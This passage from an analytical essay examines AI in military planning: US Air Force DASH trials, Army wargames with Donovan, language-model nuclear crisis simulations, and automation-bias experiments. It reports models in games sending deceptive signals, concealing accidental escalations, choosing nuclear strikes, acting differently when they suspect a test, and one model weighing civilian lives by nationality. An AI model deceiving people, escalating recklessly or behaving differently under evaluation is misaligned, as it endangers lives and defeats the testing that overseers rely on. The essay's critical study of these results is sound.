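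Their appeal to Magic: The Gathering, in which players build decks from more than 20,000 different cards, is less convincing. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) proved that no general method can work out the result from every position. The proof uses cards to build a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and rewrites symbols on a tape and can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Creatures on the table make up the tape. A creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength records its distance from the place the machine is reading. At each step one player, Alice, has to play a card that kills the creature at that place. Its death triggers another card, which creates a creature of the type the program specifies. If the program stops, Alice wins, and if it runs forever, the game is a draw. A method that always predicted the result would therefore determine whether any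 program will stop, which Turing proved impossible.

This position has little in common with the problems a commander faces. It involves no hidden information or luck, and every remaining move is forced, so the players know everything except how a very long calculation will end. Commanders more often face fairly short calculations based on uncertain facts. Even a machine that could solve every undecidable problem would still be unable to determine whether the vehicles in the valley were guarding a real air-defence battery.

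The proof also needs a tape that can grow without limit, while armies have finite forces. Even in Magic, players seldom need a solution to the general problem. Churchill and colleagues list a 60-card deck that could set up their position on the first turn of a tournament game. By then Alice would have unlimited resources and access to her whole deck. One of her cards wins the game if she has every type of land and a creature of every colour. She has the cards to meet both conditions, so she could apparently win without building the computer. Similarly, AlphaGo beat Lee even though nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-sized Go board.

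### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has run trials much closer to the work of a headquarters. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers watch military crews manage simulated battles, write tools to help them, and compare the results with what the crews can do alone.

In April 2025, DASH-1 crews worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the prototypes second.

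The task in DASH-2, in July, was to match a weapon to a target that somebody had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the series, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools therefore produced plans at about 400 times the human rate. But Claude added that some of the AI plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud.

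This mistake came from a missing rule. Air planners know that infrared sensors work poorly through cloud, and a programmer can add the rule once someone points it out. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every check. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a case where one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. A factor that nobody has thought of is harder to protect against, because no one will know to add a rule for it.

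The Department of War also said the software was about as accurate as people, which seems to conflict with Claude's warning. Both can be true if many of the human plans were flawed too.

None of the speed figures include the time needed to check the plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution (an invented figure), checking one tool's output would take more than 100 hours. The ten plans from the eight-second run would take ten minutes. If seven of them were sound, in line with the 70 per cent case, the officer would have about 0.7 sound plans for each minute of work. The human staff managed 0.19 if all three of its plans were sound, so on these assumptions the tool is still nearly four times as productive. A staff that needs only one plan can stop checking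 at the first sound one, usually within a minute or two. But the calculation assumes that the officer catches every bad plan, and it is easy to miss an error such as choosing a sensor that doesn't work through cloud.

### The 97 per cent and the 48 per cent

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, participants had to produce whole courses of action instead of choosing single weapons. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. Some problems were standard, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged. Others were more obscure, such as planning how to gather intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

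Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard. The organisers also watched for hallucinations, meaning output that a model has made up, and saw none.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and gave them one hour for problems that involved several services. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data, but here they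 had unclassified approximations. Before the experiment, people and tools both received about 20 pages of documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents when they had to act. The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress, which did not affect the software.

A practised staff working on familiar problems would almost certainly have scored above 48 per cent, though nobody knows by how much. In Ohlund's defence, war is also rushed and stressful, and it often forces junior people into jobs they barely know. A tool that stays accurate in those conditions is worth having even if it would add little in calmer ones.

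The company with the best tool had done a lot of preparation by hand. According to Ohlund, it had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever a new weapon or order arrived. The simulation also could not fully include the weather, so operators announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved cloud, so DASH-3 may have left out some of the conditions in which the tools were weakest.

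The comparison is also between the best tool and a typical crew. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives a score for the other tools or for the best crew. An air force would reasonably buy the winner, but it should first test the tool again on new problems, because the top score among several tools is often partly luck.

"Viable" may not have been a very high standard either. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's output was "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The published accounts describe evaluators judging the plans but no opposing team trying to defeat them, and KataGo would also have passed a test in which experts reviewed its moves in ordinary games.

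### One step out of 13

The Air Force's Transformational Model breaks battle management into steps small enough to write software for. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. DASH-2 covered another step, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". DASH-1 dealt with perceiving an "actionable entity", which requires someone to define what makes an entity actionable.

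In DASH-3, people had settled most of the problem before any tool started work on it.

| Part of the problem | Who settled it in DASH-3 |
|---|---|
| What task to plan for | The organisers |
| The commander's intent | The organisers, in the briefing documents |
| How likely each weapon is to defeat a given target | The organisers, in spreadsheets |
| The weather | Operators, by hand |
| How to put the briefing into a form the best tool could use | The company that built the tool |
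| The proposed plans | The crews and the tools |
| Whether a plan was viable | Air Force evaluators |

Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. He expects them to become small services inside a larger command system. Developers could write services for the other 12 steps, but errors would accumulate. If each of 13 tools were right 97 per cent of the time, and no later step caught an earlier mistake, about 67 per cent of plans would be error-free (0.97¹³).

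In May 2026 the Air Force began to link such tools in a larger experiment called MASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator" that let different companies' software exchange data, according to ExecutiveGov. Ohlund said afterwards that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026). The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the software as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. That seems optimistic, given how much work went into preparing one tool for one set of problems in DASH-3.

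In another DASH in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* lists the experiment's tasks as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the research laboratory, spoke mainly about workload. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), she said that airmen and Space Force personnel face the same pressure to make sense of large amounts of data quickly, and that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up their attention. Speed and workload are worth measuring, but they do not show whether the plans were better than in 2025, or whether mistakes passed from one linked tool to the next.

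### The US Army North wargame

The Army War College had a much worse experience with a different kind of tool, Scale AI's planning tool Donovan. Staff officers from US Army North, the Army's headquarters for defending the American homeland, used it in a week-long classified wargame that the college held in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan's movement times were guesses, that it could not reason about geography, and that it lost track of earlier rounds of work unless its users managed its memory. The faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not fund improvements.

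The gap between Donovan's results and those of the best DASH-3 tool probably reflects engineering and the choice of task more than any limit on what AI can do. Both were AI planning aids from 2025, but Donovan was a general language model without a calculator, while developers had spent two weeks fitting the DASH tool to one type of problem and a checked set of data. A headquarters planning a homeland campaign also has fewer clear right answers than a crew rerouting aircraft.

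Two later exercises with Donovan are harder to interpret. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team planning for the Pacific asked Donovan for ideas early on. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay," and the delay nearly lost the team the game.

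On 1 July, officers on a strategy course worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf say this shows that machines cannot reason abductively, because nothing in the scenario pointed to the island. But the officers missed it too, and the model behind Donovan had learned from a vast amount of public text that must have included a great deal about China and Taiwan. It seems more likely that Donovan answered the question as the officers had framed it. Wilcox and Metcalf claim that no amount of prompting would have helped, but they do not describe anyone asking Donovan what the group had overlooked.

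They accept that their evidence is anecdotal. A paper on the website of Scale AI, which makes Donovan, similarly warns that AI wargaming produces promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing. DASH-3 at least compared people and machines on the same problems, with a published score for each.

### Viable plans for the wrong aim

The DASH-3 evaluators judged each plan against an intent that the organisers had written. For the drifting ship, the intent was to protect it, so a good plan might send escorts and a tug. But if the commander cared mainly about the crew and the secret equipment on board, and the enemy was close, it might be better to take the crew off and sink the ship. A tool's escort plans could then all be viable without any of them being what the commander needed. Similarly, the tools had to plan how to collect information about the electromagnetic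 signal, but someone would still have had to work out what it meant.

Nobody in DASH asked the software to choose an aim, so none of this shows that software is bad at choosing one. Such a choice would be difficult to score because the evaluators would first have to agree on the right aim, and two good commanders might disagree about whether to save the ship.

One argument for planning by hand is that people who work through a problem are more likely to notice that the aim is mistaken. Wilcox and Pfaff make a related point with Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aim is mistaken in 30 per cent of operations, that a staff planning by hand notices and corrects half of these mistakes, and that a staff relying on the tool notices none. The aim is then right 85 per cent of the time with hand planning and 70 per cent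 with the tool. At the viability rates scored in DASH-3, 41 per cent of plans made by hand would be both viable and directed at the right aim (0.85 × 0.48), compared with 68 per cent of plans made with the tool (0.70 × 0.97).

On those figures the tool is clearly better, even though it makes people less likely to question the aim. But if an experienced staff planning by hand on familiar ground could produce viable plans 90 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of its plans would be both viable and directed at the right aim (0.85 × 0.90), which is more than the tool achieves. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the 48 per cent was due to inexperience and unfamiliar problems. A staff could also let the tool write the plans and use the time saved to question the aim. If it caught as many mistaken aims as the hand planners do, 82 per cent of the plans would meet both conditions (0.85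 × 0.97).

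## Crisis simulations: how language models read an opponent

The planning tools in the Air Force trials faced no opponent, so the trials could not show whether software can work out what an enemy is thinking, which is the main task in an international crisis. A rival that moves missiles towards a border may be preparing to attack, bluffing, or guarding against an attack it expects, and one satellite picture can fit all three. Researchers have tested language models on this kind of problem by having them play national leaders in invented crises.

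### Two early studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five language models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on people's preferences between answers. Elbaum and Panter repeated the study in 2025 and found much less escalation when they prompted the models for private thoughts about reducing risk. These early results therefore depended a good deal on how people had trained and instructed the models.

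*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a two-move wargame. In the game, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president. By the second move, an American AI-enabled weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China tries either to escalate or to keep things as they are.

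The players had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams, they could have missed fairly large differences. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, so greater ability did not make a model more like a human team.

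Lamparth and colleagues then told the models that the simulated team members were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths. Neither description significantly changed the team's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony". A model like this would be a poor stand-in for a particular general or cabinet.

This result concerns descriptions of the players' own side, though later writers have sometimes taken it as a failure to understand opponents. Like the experts, all three models responded to whether China was trying to escalate. But the scenario made China's attitude fairly plain, so the game did not test whether a model could detect a hidden intention.

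### How Payne's simulation worked

Kenneth Payne, whose earlier defence of machine strategy Hunter and Bowen criticised, built a game around hidden intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army.

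On every turn, each model assessed the situation and then forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) explains that he wanted to learn why the models acted as they did, and the separate steps gave him a written record of about 750,000 words.

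The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-valued option gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or something higher on the scale. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that results like this produced alarming headlines. Such choices made up a much smaller share of individual actions. Payne counts 28 that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made one more on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 actions, or about 11 per cent. Some of these were only threats, because the scale ranks a threat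 to destroy cities above a strike on a military target. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only once because a model chose it.

### Forecasts of the opponent's next move

Payne measured both forecasts and honesty in points on his scale.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
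| Actions within 50 points of the model's own signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions at least 50 points above the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Actions at least 50 points below the signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |

The forecasts look fairly good, but the scale makes them look better than they are. All the conventional options lie between 0 and 100, so a model that forecast a border raid, worth 50 points, would count as correct whether the opponent returned its troops to their starting positions or launched an all-out conventional war. Higher up the scale, neighbouring options are usually 75 to 150 points apart, so a forecast that is one step out counts as wrong. The scores are also hard to interpret because Payne compares the models only with one another, not with a simple rule. Predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move, for example, might have done quite well in a long, slow game.

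GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint, and its opponents acted on average 43 points higher than it had forecast. Gemini erred in the opposite direction, overestimating its opponents by 55 points. A staff relying on these models for warnings would therefore have risked missing escalation with GPT-5.2 and raising false alarms with Gemini.

Payne considers the models' written portraits of their rivals remarkably perceptive and says they emerged organically. Some clearly came from play, such as Claude's observation that GPT-5.2 had twice bluffed about nuclear weapons and then backed down. But another of his examples, GPT-5.2's description of its opponent as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk, came from the intelligence briefing for its role, which described the opposing leader in almost the same words. Using a briefing this way is helpful, but it is much easier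 than working out an opponent's character from its moves.

### Signals and deception

The models reasoned about what a rival would conclude from their behaviour. One wrote that the other side "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Nobody had told the models to deceive, but the game required a public signal and a private action on every turn, which made deception an obvious option.

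Payne thinks Claude was the most skilful deceiver. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its higher-level actions exceeded its signals. He reads this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. However, he sorted the turns by the level of the action, so part of the pattern would appear without any strategy. If a player's actions differed from its signals at random, the highest actions would still tend to exceed their signals, just as very tall men tend to be taller than their fathers. Over all its turns, Claude went above its signal 18 per cent of the time and below it 11 per cent, a much weaker tendency.

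The paper also gives two accounts of when a player saw its rival's signal. One passage describes signals as messages an opponent could weigh before acting. In the detailed description of the procedure, each signal appears only on the following turn, next to the action the rival actually took. If the program worked that way, a false signal could not have misled anyone about the move it came with. It could still have damaged or built up trust for later turns, so the models had something to gain from managing their reputations. But this would be very different from the deception that worries a commander, in which the enemy sends a false signal before attacking.

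### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear option, even an announcement, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would raise it by one to three steps. That side learned that the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action.

There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none ever disclosed one. After one accident, Claude remarked that it might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Keeping quiet may have been reasonable, because a side that had escalated on purpose could also claim an accident, so an opponent would have little reason to believe the claim.

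The opposing models treated accidental escalations as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov avoided a related mistake in 1983 by judging a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

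Players often did go beyond their signals on purpose, so the models were not always wrong to assume intent. Payne's figures imply that actions exceeded signals by at least 50 points about 105 times. If that count includes the accidental rises, as one of his examples suggests, accidents could explain up to 44 per cent of those surprises. Some accidents were probably too small to be included, so the real share may be lower. Still, a model that put every surprise down to intent would have been wrong fairly often, and any model that had had an accident itself had evidence that a surprise could be unintended.

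The models could propose that an opponent's escalation was not deliberate. In one game, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be unable to control its escalation. Payne treats this as a misreading, because he thinks Claude was deliberately going further than it had signalled. But Claude had an accident in at least one game of the same type, so GPT-5.2 may have been partly right. This bears on the dispute over whether machines can perform abduction, because a model did propose a good hypothesis, although the models were much worse at working out when it applied.

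### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew about, although half of these ended in an outright win well before the deadline. Results against other models differed greatly between the two groups.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
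| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Most of this change came from GPT-5.2. The average value of its actions rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed from just under 200. The deadline therefore made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as the other two overall, and it was no longer the one player that opponents could safely pressure. Claude's record against GPT-5.2 went from 3–0 to 0–3, while its record against Gemini changed only from 3–0 to 2–1.

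With so few games, luck could explain this, but not very well. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread randomly across its 12 games against other models, the chance of all six falling in the eight deadline games would have been about 3 per cent.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change in its behavior. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and was close to winning outright. It noted that GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, which under the rules gained it enough territory to win the game. Gemini made a similar mistake. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat.

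Claude and Gemini had learned from GPT-5.2's past behaviour but did not account for the reasons behind it, which no longer applied. GPT-5.2 could be patient as long as another turn remained. On the last turn it was losing, and patience would guarantee defeat. Claude and Gemini had the same information about the deadline as GPT-5.2, so they could have worked this out without learning anything more about their opponent. A commander could make the same mistake about an enemy who has held back for months but is about to run out of fuel.

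GPT-5.2's choice made good sense within the game. In a contest over mining rights, it reasoned on turn 15, the last turn, that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover", and it ordered a limited nuclear strike. It mentioned the risk of retaliation, but the game ended before anyone could retaliate. A real government would still have to deal with the consequences.

The deadline may also not have been the cause. The games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and two of the four deadline scenarios told players that their state's survival was at stake. One of these also said that success required decisive nuclear action. But GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in the other two deadline scenarios and two of four in the survival scenarios, so it apparently could win without being told that survival was at stake. Running each scenario both with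 and without a deadline would settle the question.

### Later simulations with different rules

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, called Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The two sides avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

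They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot explain why their results differ from Payne's. Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis down. League and Dawson instead suspect the game's objectives. Both could be right, because an order to win may lead a model to draw on training texts about winning. But if the same model finds a way out of a crisis until someone tells it to win, the training texts cannot fully explain its behavior.

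RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports another set of simulations, which produced mostly stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Nuclear use was usually limited, and decisive victories were rare. The report's author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people, which lends the results some support, although one person's exercises and simulations may share the same assumptions. In Payne's tournament, every contest between different models had a winner, but his rules gave the win to whichever side held more territory at the end, so a stalemate was almost impossible.

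*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, with single questions about 76 crisis scenarios. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. The models had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, and to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

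Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only about 4 percentage points. The change was much larger in Payne's tournament, where GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. The comparison is loose because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when answering a question. Still, it suggests that alarming wording matters less than a long contest that somebody has to win.

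Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On average, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 47 per cent. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's models rarely played each other twice in the same scenario, so nobody knows how many of his games would have gone the same way if replayed.

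### Scoring forecasts and scoring judgement

A simulation can score a model's forecast of its opponent's next move against the move the opponent then makes. The program also records which moves were accidents. After every surprising move, Payne could therefore have asked each model, and a group of officers, how likely it was that the other side had intended it, then checked the answers against that record. This would have been a far more direct measure of how well models read an opponent than counting nuclear strikes.

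How far a leader ought to escalate can't be checked this way, because it depends on how bad losing the territory would be compared with risking a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues don't claim to have correct answers, and they point out that experts disagree too. Neither they nor Payne had human players for comparison. Real leaders are an imperfect substitute, because they had much more to lose than a game, while the people in Payne's simulation are only mentioned in a line of a briefing. This difference matters when his models look reckless beside states, which have used no nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

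The designers also decided what winning meant. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a model that chose a lower option than its opponent always lost territory, and territory decided the game. The game did not reward avoiding war. The models may be unable to compromise, or they may have avoided compromise because it could not win. League and Dawson's first two games suggest that some models will compromise when the rules allow it.

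The list of options also affects the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with an extra choice, "None of the above", and the models chose it in 19 per cent of the crisis cases. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list, but they often added a condition, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, which may be the most important part in a real crisis.

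Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, goes further, arguing that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or policy without safety evidence that outsiders can audit. One of his concerns is that a model may act both as a player and as the umpire who decides what happens next, so that its descriptions of events shape the simulated world. Payne's fixed rules avoid this problem, but they reward escalation. Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for failures in AI systems. Looking for failures seems a sensible use of Payne's results, which show that two of the three models missed an obvious change in an opponent's incentives. This is worth knowing even if nobody can say how often it would happen outside the game.

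### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute and several developers have reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This is a serious problem for simulations, because a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing real is at stake. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), for example, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

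This is hard to correct for because the effect could go either way. A model that treats the scenario as a game may launch missiles as casually as a person playing on a computer. One that treats it as a likely safety test may be more cautious. Human players also know they are in a game, and League and Dawson note that wargames make people more eager to act than they would be in reality. But people in a headquarters know when they are no longer in a game. A model that treats dramatic crises as likely tests might treat a real one the same way, since the messages it receives would look much the same.

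### Which changes should alter the answer

Payne concludes that the models' reasoning is sophisticated and that framing can transform their behaviour. He warns that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The warning is sound, but responding to a change in framing is a fault only when the change should not affect the decision. A good strategist should act differently when time is running out. The deadline results therefore partly support GPT-5.2's reasoning, and they count against the reasoning of opponents that predicted it would behave as before.

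Some differences in what models recommend to different countries may be reasonable too, because states have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should know them. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. When the models could give longer explanations, a quarter of their answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

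Other changes are much harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that nuclear choices varied with the language of the prompt, although the situation was the same. In an informal test from November, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery and kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, did not show this pattern, so a result for one model may not hold even for a closely related one.

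The models also handled doubtful intelligence unevenly. One of Payne's scenarios warned players of an imminent nuclear attack by the other side. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that its briefing gave only moderate confidence in the intelligence, with significant gaps. It first sent its forces back to their starting positions, and it eventually won. In another game with the same warning, Gemini decided that the time for a first strike was running out and chose all-out nuclear war on turn four. Its opponent, GPT-5.2, had been escalating, so Gemini had more reason for alarm than Claude did. Still, any commander would want an adviser to question the intelligence as Claude did. A single game cannot show whether Claude would do so again.

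An officer who wants a model's assessment of what an enemy intends could test it with little effort by asking the question several times, changing details that should not matter, such as the names of the countries, and then changing one that should, such as how long the enemy can wait. If the answer changes with the irrelevant details but not with the relevant one, the assessment is of little use, even if the reasoning given for it is persuasive.

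## Experiments on people who use decision aids

An officer will test a model's assessment only if they are inclined to doubt it. Armies that promise to keep a person in charge assume that this person will notice the machine's errors and overrule them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, would undermine that promise. Researchers can measure this bias by giving people advice that is right or wrong at random. Such advice contains no information, so any accuracy people lose by following it shows how much they deferred to the machine.

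### Following advice that is right half the time

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, each respondent played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at it. In most rounds, a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then recommended an answer, and the respondent could keep or change their own.

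Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Because there were two possible answers and the team member's advice was random, it must have contradicted them in about half the rounds, so they switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored respondents on a single index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People at the bottom of the index switched to the algorithm's answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The estimated rate peaked at 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their knowledge. But the rise from the bottom to the middle is small, and few people were near the top of the index. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions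 about AI correctly.

Switching was sometimes reasonable. Respondents got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice, and these respondents could not know that the algorithm's answers were guesses too.

Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had more to lose by following advice. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

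Participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, they reversed 58 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. These figures imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they were still using some of what they had seen. But they knew nothing about the robot's record, and it had told them that it could be wrong. Those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often.

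Future officers may be harder to mislead. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, it misled the cadets an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. (The headline figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent are lower because they also count rounds in which the algorithm was right.)

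Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and people who can see the answer on their own need advice less. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

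### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who overrode correct information from their combat system. Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians in their experiment rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias.

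That figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at rounds in which the algorithm's advice differed from the user's answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and the algorithm gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the user's answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer was counted as having rejected correct advice.

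There is better evidence that confidence makes people resist advice. In the larger survey, people who got every practice round right switched to the algorithm's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Whether an experienced officer's resistance helped or did harm would depend on how good the aid was.

### Aids that help and aids that get in the way

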